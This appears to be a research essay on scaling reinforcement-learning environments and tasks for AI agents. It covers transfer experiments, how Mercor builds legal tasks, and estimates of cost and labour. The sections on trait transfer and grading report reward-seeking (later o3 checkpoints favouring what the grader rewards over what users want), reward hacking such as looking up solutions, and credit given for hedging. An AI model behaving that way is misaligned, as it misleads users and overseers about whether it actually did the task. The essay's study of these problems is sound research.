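*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of adding practice. Trajectory scaling collects more attempts at the same tasks. Task scaling adds new goals, constraints or starting conditions but keeps the same software. Environment scaling changes the rules of the software, such as which actions are available, what they do and what feedback the model gets.

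Running the pivot-table task in the simulated copy of Excel 64 times instead of 16 adds attempts. Asking for a sales forecast from a different dataset adds a task. Replacing Excel with an accounting program that has its own commands adds an environment. For doubtful cases, Zhang and colleagues propose counting two programs as the same environment if a model could never tell them apart by using them. Rewriting the Excel copy in another programming language would therefore not add an environment.

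By this definition, many published counts of environments are closer to counts of tasks. Xiaomi's 120,000 coding environments differ mainly in the codebase the model starts from. Mercor's "worlds" contain different files and emails but the same applications.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model needs training in more environments to handle unfamiliar software, though their paper contains no experiments. They accept that training on more tasks may provide most of the practical benefit when the software never changes. Training on more tasks could suit a company that wants a model to work in its own accounting system, but a model for the whole economy would have to work in thousands of systems.

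### More kinds of problem

The clearest test of task variety comes from *RLVE* by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), who wrote 400 small programs. Each program generates an unlimited number of problems of one kind and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list of numbers, completing a Sudoku grid and finding a route through a network. The model can't run code, so it has to reason in text. Once it solves 90% of the hardest problems a program currently generates, the program starts generating harder ones.

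Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 of the programs and used 50 problems from each as a test. They then trained four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the other programs. Each larger set included the smaller ones, and the rest of the training setup stayed the same. All four models did better on the unseen kinds of problem as the number of programs increased. Since even one program can generate endless problems, models trained on fewer programs must have done worse because their problems were less varied, not because they had too few.

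A second experiment used all 400 programs to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the programs raised its average score across six maths, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points. Continuing with the original problems instead for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by only 0.49 points.

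Variety may not explain all of that difference, because the new programs also adjusted their difficulty to suit the model. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on 256 programs with a fixed range of difficulty, the results were worse, even though the range included every level that the adjustable programs had reached.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of tasks constant instead in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 problems that asked it to write a function from examples, and another copy on 5,000 of those problems plus 5,000 of each of three other kinds: predicting a function's output, working out its input, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The copy trained on the mixed set scored better on maths tests, which neither set had covered. On coding tests, the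 copy trained on one kind of problem solved slightly more on its first attempt, but the copy trained on the mixed set solved more when each had ten attempts.

More tasks of the same kind helped much less. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000, scores still levelled off early and improved little. A developer with a fixed number of tasks should therefore spread them across several kinds of work, even if the model becomes slightly less reliable at the most familiar kind.

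However, both experiments mostly varied the tasks rather than the environment, by Zhang and colleagues' definition. The model always read a problem and wrote an answer. It never had to learn how an unfamiliar tool behaved, which an office worker has to do after changing jobs.

### Unfamiliar tools and rules

Transfer looks much weaker when the tools and rules change. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; SearchQA, which provides a search engine for answering questions; TextCraft, where the model makes items by the rules of the game Minecraft; ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text; and BabyAI, a simple grid world. The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model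 gained or lost.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The average gain was 41 points in the environment used for training and 3.4 points in the others. For the smaller model, the averages were 51 and 3.3.

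Individual results varied widely around those averages. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score more than the SearchQA score. The untrained model had pasted whole shopping requests into the search box, but after training it searched for the key details, which helped in both environments. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, because BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and the model came to rely on that list.

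Transfer between tasks in a single environment was far stronger. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easier tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. This suggests that developers will need to keep adding new environments after they can stop adding tasks to one the model has learned.

Xi and colleagues also found that a model can learn several environments in turn without forgetting much. A model that trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only there, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. But adding an environment doesn't always help with others. When a model trained in BabyAI after TextCraft, its WebShop score dropped from 38.3 to 23.0.

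*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used more environments, and they looked more like ordinary software. AI agents built 85 simulated services with 842 tools in seven areas, including commerce, travel and finance. Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained first to copy example conversations and then with reinforcement learning. Their scores on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use over several turns, rose as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 to 85.

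The second rise was smaller than the first, but the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first. Xu and colleagues interpret the smaller rise as diminishing returns, though steady returns would also produce it.

Comparisons with two other projects show that the number of environments alone is a poor guide to how much a model improves. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 33.5 on BFCL before training and 48.5 after training on the 85 environments. With the other projects' training sets, it reached 45.0 with 191 environments and 40.8 with 526. The comparison is rough because the projects also used different training methods, and the set of 191 gave the best result for the 8-billion-parameter model.

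The gains were also uneven across fields. In a test of simulated customer service, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 32% to 44% on airline requests but fell from 22% to 13% on telecoms requests. The seven training areas included travel but not telecoms. The two smaller models also got worse at telecoms.

Developers might need fewer environments if models could work through one general-purpose setting. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, gave models a plain simulated computer with a command line, a file system and Python. They trained models on reading tasks in which the models had to find the background documents among the computer's files. The training tasks didn't target coding or any of the tests, yet performance improved in maths, science, long documents, following instructions and software engineering.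 If models can do most office work through files and code, developers won't have to clone every application. Work that depends on a specialised program that models can't operate this way would still need its own environment.

### From law to medicine

The closest evidence about occupations comes from Mercor, which stands to gain if training on its tasks works and the benefits spread. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, January 2026) describes a run in which the company Applied Compute trained GLM-4.6, an open model with 355 billion parameters, for one epoch on 874 tasks set in 50 worlds. The model was tested on APEX-Agents, a Mercor benchmark that, according to Epoch AI, has 160 tasks each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. None of the benchmark's tasks or worlds appeared in the training set. The share of tasks the model solved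 on the first attempt nearly doubled overall, from 3.8%, and tripled in corporate law.

A month later, *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) described a larger run that trained the newer GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. The trained model solved 26.6% of the corporate law tasks. This was the $500,000 run that Foody described in the Sequoia Capital talk, where he gave the starting score as 4.7%. Because the starting model also changed between the two runs, comparing them doesn't show how much the extra tasks helped.

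Training changed how the model worked. It ran code in 98% of attempts, up from 19%, and took 43 steps on average, down from 72. Before training, GLM-4.7 often repeated failing commands or opened the wrong documents. Finding the right file and checking figures with code are useful in all three professions and in many others.

Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested the same trained model on three benchmarks outside the training set.

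| Benchmark | What it tests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations, rated at least as good as a professional's | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| Toolathlon | Multi-step work across 32 applications | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| APEX | Professional problems with all files supplied and no tools | 52.5% | 58.2% |

On APEX, the model improved most in medicine and law, and its scores in finance fell slightly. Medicine improved even though the training tasks covered only law, consulting and corporate finance. In one example, both the trained and untrained versions chose the right categories of medical test, but only the trained version included important details, such as which veins to scan. It had apparently learned to be thorough and applied that habit to medical knowledge it already had.

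The size of these gains is uncertain. The GDPval result comes from a single run, and on APEX-Agents the original and trained models used different harnesses (the software that passes information between a model and its tools). Foody and colleagues say the original model's harness often gives better scores, in which case the true gain could be larger. But harnesses can greatly raise or lower scores. Mercor's later *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that fixing faulty tools and other harness problems raised one model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7% without any training.

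That later project, published in September 2026, provides firmer evidence. After a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 1,928 tasks, the share of APEX-Agents tasks it solved at the first attempt rose from 16.1% to 27.3%. Most of the improvement remained when Mercor switched to a very different harness that gave the model only code and file tools. Scores also rose on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and stayed about level on two tests of academic knowledge. A week later, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) announced a corrected version of the benchmark that no longer rewards noncommittal answers. Earlier scores may therefore include some credit for hedging.

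In these runs, training on fewer than 2,000 tasks produced a large first improvement, some of which carried over to other professions. The runs don't establish how many tasks would make a model reliable. The trained model still failed nearly three quarters of the time, while Mercor now lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%.

### Teaching skills or bringing them out

Training on a few tasks can improve performance on many others if the model already has the skill and only needs to use it more often. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes two ways that reinforcement learning can raise a score. A model can choose a better strategy from those it saw in pretraining, or it can get better at carrying out the strategy it has chosen. In the paper's experiments, choosing a better strategy sometimes mattered more than carrying it out better. Models also learned to use different strategies for different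 problems, and varied pretraining data gave them more strategies to choose from.

The extreme case is training on just one problem. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) does this with a maths competition question about how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation, and varies how likely the model is to produce the target behaviour before reinforcement learning starts. The paper uses this experiment to argue that the training depends on coverage, meaning that the starting model must already get the answer right some of the time. Practice on a single problem can make a rare success common, but it can teach a model very little about other work.

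Before its main run, Mercor had the model practise a similarly small set of 32 tasks repeatedly, to check that its scores could rise at all. Tasks graded by comparing files were much harder to learn until Mercor improved how the grader read the files. The check exposed this fault in the training material, but it wasn't designed to measure transfer.

*Beam Model Technical Report* puts the dependence on existing behaviour into an equation:

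dR/dt = κησ

R is the average reward, t is training time, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. σ is the standard deviation of rewards among attempts at the same task. It is zero when every attempt fails, so a model that never succeeds doesn't improve.

According to the report, progress stops at a ceiling set by the tasks the starting model can solve at least once in a given number of attempts. Across 318 runs, the equation's predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. Those runs rewarded the model for following principles of behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about job skills.

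The ceiling may also rise during training, because harder tasks start to give a training signal as the model improves, as they did in the *Rufus-Air* run. The programs that Zeng and colleagues built use this by raising their difficulty in small steps. Over a long training run, a model could combine skills it already had to do something it couldn't do at the start.

Transfer between occupations therefore depends partly on pretraining. Training on other jobs may be enough to improve a model's performance on work that textbooks and websites describe well, as the medical example suggests, but it would help less with a job whose methods rarely appear in text.

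### From puzzles to occupations

Nearly all the controlled experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models might transfer more because they start with more knowledge and a wider range of strategies, but the evidence so far doesn't settle this. Xi and colleagues found almost the same average transfer for their 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models, but both are small. In Mercor's September project, a 35-billion-parameter model kept more of its gains in the new harness than the 397-billion-parameter model did. Mercor thinks this is partly because the smaller model had learned to rely on code, which the new harness also used.

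The small experiments support some practical choices. They show that training on many problems of the same kind is a poor substitute for variety, and that practice in one environment can make a model worse in another. Both problems probably occur in office work too, at least to some degree.

We can't use these results to estimate how much training for one occupation would improve performance in another. Sudoku and sorting both reward careful step-by-step reasoning and require little outside knowledge. The 50 unseen programs in *RLVE* also came from the same collection as the training programs. Skills probably transfer more easily between these tasks than from payroll to contract law, where the rules and the standards for good work are different.

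A more useful experiment would train versions of the same large model on tasks from one, three and thirty professions, then test each version on professions it hadn't practised. No frontier developer appears to have published results from such an experiment, or from one that varies the number of applications used in training and measures performance on unfamiliar workplace software. Mercor's runs come closest in subject matter, but they test only one number of professions, comparing a model trained on three with one that didn't have that training.

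That point suggests a different way to estimate the total. Some habits, such as finding the right file and checking the result, seem to be common to many jobs. Developers could teach these once and then add whatever each occupation needs:

training tasks = shared tasks + occupations × specific tasks per occupation

Suppose a model could learn the shared habits from 10,000 varied tasks. If each of the 894 occupations then needed 100 tasks of its own, the total would be about 99,000 tasks, or 250 labour-years at five hours per task. With 500 per occupation, it would be 457,000 tasks, or 1,100 labour-years. Doubling the number of shared tasks would add only 10,000 tasks in either case.

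Even if general habits transfer, the total training needed therefore depends on how much specific practice each job still requires. That amount will stay high if Ord is right that reinforcement learning produces narrow gains, but it could be close to zero for some occupations if pretraining has already supplied most of the specific knowledge.

### What else carries over

Useful skills aren't the only things that spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that reinforcement learning can strengthen traits that the grader was never meant to reward. They use the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. Put simply:

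change in a trait's average ∝ covariance of the trait and the reward

The covariance is positive when attempts that show the trait tend to score better than those that don't. For example, if attempts that recheck their totals earn higher scores, the model will recheck more often. It will also sound more confident if confident-sounding attempts earn higher scores, whether or not it is right. The equation's predictions closely matched the changes that Soubki and colleagues observed in language models trained with GRPO.

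The number of environments affects which traits training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a framework which predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and does that, even if the user wanted something else.

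Suppose a run has 10,000 training steps. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced at every step. If the steps are split evenly across 100 environments, the trick is useful in only 100 steps. Working out what the grader rewards could help at all 10,000 steps in either case, so variety gives it an advantage over the narrow trick. Variety favors planning and careful checking for the same reason, which is why varied training is attractive.

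*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety can make it dominant by the end of training. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run and taught them that their grader rewarded something different from what their users wanted. Versions from later in the run were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to reproduce the result by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Neither experiment varied the number of environments, so they don't directly test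 the prediction about variety.

Reward-seeking does little harm when graders reward exactly what users want, but it causes trouble when many graders make the same mistake. The first version of APEX-Agents, a benchmark covering three professions, gave credit for noncommittal answers. If training tasks had the same flaw, a model could learn to hedge in all three professions and carry the habit into others. Developers who add environments to broaden a model's skills therefore also need graders that don't share the same errors.

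## The expert labour and money needed to build the tasks

Writing a good grader requires knowing the work, so AI companies pay lawyers to write the graders for legal tasks. Estimates in task-hours leave out this labour. Turning them into a budget also requires knowing how many hours experts spend building each hour of task time and what those hours cost.

### Building a legal task

In the talk that Sequoia Capital published, Foody described how Mercor builds a task in corporate law:

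1. A lawyer from a large firm, such as Latham & Watkins, writes a scenario based on a real project.
2. The lawyer outlines the project's data room, which holds all its messages, emails and files, down to the file sizes. Language models help to write the documents.
3. Mercor loads the documents into clones of Google Workspace, where the model will have to search for them.
4. The lawyer writes a prompt. In Foody's example, the model has to compare the maximum liability of two oil companies under a petroleum law.
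5. The lawyer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria that an accurate answer meets.
6. The model that the customer wants to improve attempts the task about ten times. Reviewers and AI agents then check that the scores match the quality of the attempts.

The last step matters because a training run may produce 100 attempts, and the rubric has to rank them as lawyers would. It also has to resist reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. A loose rubric for the liability question might give full marks to an answer that lists every figure in the data room. One person told Barber and Denain that a coding model might look up the solution online or read later versions of the code, which contain the fix. Their interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds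 of revision.

*The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts now spend most of their time making tasks harder, because frontier models solve the first versions too easily. Mechanize pays its software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects each to make one good task a week, which comes to about $8,000 in salary per task.

### What tasks and environments cost

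Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to the people Barber and Denain interviewed around the start of 2026. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gave a range of $50 to $10,000 and mentioned customers who pay $2,000 per legal task. Foody's example of a typical cost was $1,500 for ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, plus Mercor's margin. Mercor's prices also depend on how much a better model is worth to the customer.

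Environments cost more, but many tasks can share one. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. If each copy hosts 200 tasks, it adds between $100 and $1,500 to the cost of each task. Companies can also reuse environments for later models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies.

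Cloning the economy's main software looks affordable, since 1,000 applications at $300,000 each would cost $300 million. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) reports that Mercor has bought Deeptune, whose team recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Low-quality clones are a bigger problem than the price. One AI company researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders use AI to produce buggy websites that are useless for training.

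The price also depends on whether the buyer gets exclusive access. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A task that costs $2,000 with exclusivity might therefore cost $400 to $500 without it. Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers. Non-exclusive deals make broad coverage cheaper for each company, but they also let its competitors train on the same tasks.

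### The argument for expensive tasks

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They started from the compute that a company uses on one task over the task's lifetime:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts × 5 runs = $2,400

The $15 was what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues treat this price as the cost of compute because xAI could have sold the same computing time to customers. The 500,000 tokens were their forecast for 2026. With 100,000 tokens, which was typical of 2025, the formula gives $480, close to the $500 they considered the minimum a company should spend on a task that year.

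Erdil and colleagues expected spending per task to rise in proportion to compute per task. They argue that tasks and compute are complementary inputs, so a shortage of one wastes the other. If a company spends $2,400 on compute for a poor task that cost $100, it loses far more on the compute than it saved on the task. They also expected AI companies to move from mass-produced tasks to tasks made by full-time experts, which is what Mechanize sells.

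Complementarity doesn't tell a company how much to spend on each input, however. Suppose performance depends on spending on tasks, D, and spending on compute, C, in this way:

performance = Dᵃ × Cᵇ

With a fixed total budget, performance is highest when the ratio of task spending to compute spending, D/C, equals the ratio of their exponents, a/b. Spending on tasks should then rise in proportion to spending on compute, as Erdil and colleagues say, but the two should be equal only if a equals b. If a is a tenth of b, $2,400 of compute justifies only $240 for the task. Erdil and colleagues don't estimate either exponent.

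### A lower estimate of compute

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave a lower estimate of the compute cost in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He guessed that a long rollout on a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 and that a company might run 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, for a total of $10 to $1,000. He agreed that companies could reasonably spend a similar order of magnitude on building the task.

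The two estimates roughly agree on the number of rollouts, since 64 in each of five runs makes 320. They differ on the cost per rollout, which Erdil and colleagues put at $7.50. When a reader raised this in the comments, Greenblatt replied that companies also train on many smaller tasks, and that the price customers pay can easily be three times the compute cost.

The markup may be even larger. In a podcast recorded in July 2026, SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's margin on API sales at 85% or more, according to 许's Chinese-language account, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. At that margin, compute that sells for $7.50 costs the company about $1.13, close to the top of Greenblatt's range. The $7.50 figure is still the right one for a company that doesn't have enough chips to meet demand, because each rollout then uses compute it could have sold.

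Another reader of Redwood Research's blog thought Greenblatt's estimate was ten to a hundred times too low, because a run might have 100 steps with 100 rollouts each. But a run would normally spread those 10,000 rollouts over many tasks.

The table compares the two estimates with two training runs whose costs are known.

| Estimate or run | Compute per task in one run | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
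| Erdil and colleagues | $480 | 64 rollouts at $7.50 |
| Mercor's run on GLM-4.7 | About $280 | $500,000 for 1,800 tasks |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 | About $55 | $2.6 million for 47,000 prompts, assuming 30 steps |
| Greenblatt | $10 to $1,000 | 100 to 1,000 rollouts at $0.10 to $1, possibly over several runs |

Both runs fall within Greenblatt's range, though they used open models that are probably cheaper to run than frontier models. Tasks can also cost more than compute. At $2,000 each, the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's run would have cost $3.6 million, seven times as much as the compute.

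Greenblatt also considered what a company could buy for $1 billion, about a thirtieth of OpenAI's expected spending in 2025. The last column of the table shows the number of training tasks for each of the 10,045 O*NET tasks that a model could practise without a body.

| Price per training task | Training tasks for $1 billion | Training tasks per O*NET task |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 million | About 1,000 |
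| $1,000 | 1 million | About 100 |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | About 10 |

At $1,000 per task, the money would buy the million tasks in the O*NET illustration. $100 pays for only about an hour of a software engineer's time, but Greenblatt expects engineers to make many similar environments in one batch. That would let them put more work into the shared design.

### The price prediction a year later

Erdil and colleagues were right about coding. By July 2026, frontier AI companies were willing to pay more than $5,000 for a single decent coding task, according to Kan and colleagues. In the podcast that 许 reported on, SemiAnalysis said the best ones sold for more than $10,000.

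Typical prices may be much lower. Foody said in the Sequoia Capital talk that some frontier companies might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such customer would pay $100 million a month. Yet Mercor's total revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, or about $102 million a month, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Either orders of that size were rare or their average price was well below $2,000, but the public figures don't show which. In the comments on the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt had said that Mechanize's prediction was probably at least ten times too high for the average environment.

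Erdil and colleagues also predicted that companies would move away from automatically generated tasks, but that prediction has held up less well. DeepSeek credits nearly all of V4.1-Flash's gains to tasks and environments from automated pipelines. OpenAI and Anthropic may rely more on experts, but they don't publish the proportions.

Coding tasks may have become expensive because useful tasks get harder to write as models improve, rather than because compute costs rose. Xiaomi's $55 and Mercor's $280 are small next to a price of $5,000. *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025) describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by an AI agent. At first all of them could find tasks that the agent failed, but six months later only 20 could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and asked for tasks that would take a person more than ten hours, and all 100 could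 contribute again.

The example also suggests that a task library will need replacing, and that the replacements will cost more because longer tasks usually take more expert time to build.

### How much expert time is available

Mercor's experts logged 2,517,000 hours in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kan and colleagues. That is about 1,250 labour-years, or 5,000 a year at that rate. Some of those hours probably went into benchmarks and other work, so the total is an upper limit on the time Mercor's experts spent building training tasks.

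Kan and colleagues put Mercor's average pay at just over $100 an hour. About two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to 茄子's (2026) Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂*. Customers therefore pay about $150 per expert hour. At that rate, the hours worked in the second quarter would have brought in about $380 million, which is plausible for a fast-growing company that took in $614 million over the half-year.

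Supply has probably grown since then. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* that Mercor's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) passed $2 billion in June. The research firm Sacra estimates that the figure had reached $3 billion by the end of October. At $150 per expert hour, $3 billion a year would pay for 20 million hours, or 10,000 labour-years.

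Mercor is the largest of several suppliers. Kan and colleagues put annualised revenue at more than $1 billion each for Surge and Handshake, and around $100 million each for Fleet, Mechanize and AfterQuery. AI companies also build tasks themselves. Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to the work full-time in May 2026, which could add as many as 3,000 labour-years a year. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI has been building its own team of experts, which lets it avoid paying suppliers' margins.

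The industry's customers are few and very large. The Information found that 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make foundation models. The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion a year by 2030. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. That figure covers all data labelling, so the amount for environments is smaller.

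The SemiAnalysis podcast gave the highest estimate, putting frontier companies' combined budgets for reinforcement learning data at well over $10 billion in 2026. The suppliers that Kan and colleagues list had annualised revenue of only about $4 billion to $5 billion in mid-2026. In-house work and growth later in the year could explain some of the difference.

Compute still costs far more than building tasks. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That figure includes the compute used to serve customers, so it overstates the cost of training. In the comments on the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt expected companies to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning compute. An established industry could supply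 more chips, but nobody yet knew how to expand task-building quickly without wasting money.

### From task-hours to labour-years

The next table assumes that experts spend two hours building a task for every hour it would take a person to complete, so a five-hour task takes ten hours to build. It also assumes that their time costs $150 an hour, which is Foody's example of expert pay and roughly what Mercor's customers pay on average.

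| | Based on occupations | Based on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | 1 million five-hour tasks | 10,000 calendar years |
| Task-hours | 5 million | 87.6 million |
| Building hours | 10 million | 175 million |
| Labour-years of building | 5,000 | 88,000 |
| Cost | $1.5 billion | $26 billion |
| Time at Mercor's rate of 5,000 labour-years a year | 1 year | 17 to 18 years |

Mercor's experts could therefore build the smaller set in about a year, for roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic each considered spending on such material in 2025 and 2026. The larger set is too big for any single supplier, but the industry as a whole may be able to build it. If AI companies spent $10 billion a year entirely on expert time at $150 an hour, they would get 33,000 labour-years annually and could finish in less than three years. However, they would have to pool their tasks, and they now often pay extra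 for exclusivity.

The assumption of two building hours per task-hour could easily be wrong. The tasks in Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark would take a person 1.8 hours on average. If each took Foody's ten hours to build, the ratio would be 5.6. If a Mechanize engineer spends a 40-hour week building a five-hour task, the ratio is 8. Automation could push the ratio well below 1.

| Building hours per task-hour | Based on occupations | Based on compute |
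|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250 labour-years, $75 million | 4,400 labour-years, $1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1,250 labour-years, $375 million | 22,000 labour-years, $6.6 billion |
| 2 | 5,000 labour-years, $1.5 billion | 88,000 labour-years, $26 billion |
| 5.6 | 14,000 labour-years, $4.2 billion | 245,000 labour-years, $74 billion |
| 8 | 20,000 labour-years, $6 billion | 350,000 labour-years, $105 billion |

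The cost varies 80-fold across these ratios, while the two estimates of task-hours differ by a factor of about 17. How developers build tasks therefore affects the budget at least as much as how many task-hours a model needs.

### Ways to save labour

One way to lower the ratio is to build tasks from existing software. In Barnett and colleagues' version, called replication training, the model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves identically. The grader compares the two programs' behaviour, so nobody has to write a rubric. Barnett and colleagues suggest starting with small encryption tools and moving on to websites, professional software and games.

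The saving could be large because one specification can define a long task. Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours preparing the specification and tests for a program that would take a person 400 hours to write. The ratio of preparation time to task time is then 0.1. At that ratio, preparing enough tasks to supply the task time in the compute-based estimate would take less than one year of Mercor's current labour.

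But nearly all of that task time would be programming. Barnett and colleagues admit that thorough tests still take a lot of engineering, and that people rarely need an exact copy of existing software. They also doubt that the method would make models good at management or at planning outside software. The method might therefore produce 10,000 years of task time while covering only a few occupations.

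Developers can also turn the history of a codebase into tasks. SWE-rebench, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis describes, starts with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. It keeps those that fixed a clearly described problem and came with tests. A language model works out how to install each program, and the pipeline then checks that at least one test fails before the fix and that all the failing tests pass after it. Only 21,336 pull requests, about 5%, become tasks, but the programmers who wrote the fixes had already done most of the human work.

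Another project, SWE-smith, gets more tasks from each codebase by adding bugs to working code. For example, it may remove a loop or have a model undo an earlier fix. It keeps a bug only if the bug breaks an existing test.

Few other occupations have public archives like these, with a record of each problem, its solution and a test. Generated environments such as those in *RLVE* and *EnvFactory* need no archive, but their puzzles and simulated services are much simpler than most office work.

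Recordings of people at work could fill part of this gap, because tasks based on them start from what someone actually did. Kan and colleagues argue that experts who invent tasks from scratch tend to make them difficult in unrealistic ways. They criticise a GDPval task in which the model plans an itinerary from a prompt of more than 1,000 words. In a real office, much of the difficulty would be gathering those details from emails, messages and websites.

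Recordings can also help with grading. Kan and colleagues say that a language model can draft most of a rubric from thousands of recordings of people doing roughly the same task. An expert then reviews the draft and weights each criterion. Recordings may also capture the software's final state, which an automatic grader can use as its target.

Covering the whole economy this way, with 2,000 five-hour recordings for each of the 10,045 non-physical O*NET tasks, would take about 50,000 labour-years of recorded work. People would be doing that work anyway, so the extra labour would be small, but employers would have to agree to share the recordings. Meta has begun tracking its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements, and after protests it let them pause the tracking for 30 minutes at a time. Its staff include lawyers, bankers and advertising specialists, but no single company employs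 people in most occupations.

AI can also make experts faster. Foody said in the Sequoia Capital talk that Mercor's experts work with an AI assistant that helps them see where a model's attempt went wrong. He also said Mercor now spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. Those salaries presumably exclude most of the experts, who are contractors. Mercor hasn't published how many expert hours the assistant saves per task.

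### Whether models can build the tasks

Foody doesn't expect models to replace the experts. In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody argued that a model can't reliably grade work beyond its own ability, so a rubric it wrote for its own mistakes would be too noisy for training. Foody thinks models can do much of the work of filling an environment with documents, but people still have to write most of the tasks and graders.

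Mercor earns its money by supplying those people, but Foody named some exceptions. A weaker model can learn from tasks a stronger one writes. In cybersecurity, one agent can attack a system while another defends it, and the outcome shows which succeeded. Some coding tasks don't need human authors either.

These exceptions suggest a way around Foody's argument. A grader doesn't have to be more capable than the model if it has information the model lacks. SWE-smith has the location of each bug because it inserted the bug. A model could similarly build an accounting task by hiding an error in a set of accounts and checking whether another copy of itself finds it. This method suits tasks with a fact to discover, but it would be much less useful for judging whether legal advice is sensible, because nobody can hide the right answer in advance.

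The evidence so far is mixed. DeepSeek's results show that generated tasks can produce large gains, at least in areas where a program can check the answers. But when models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful. An evaluation needs most of the same parts as a training task, so this result supports Foody's view for work that requires judgement.

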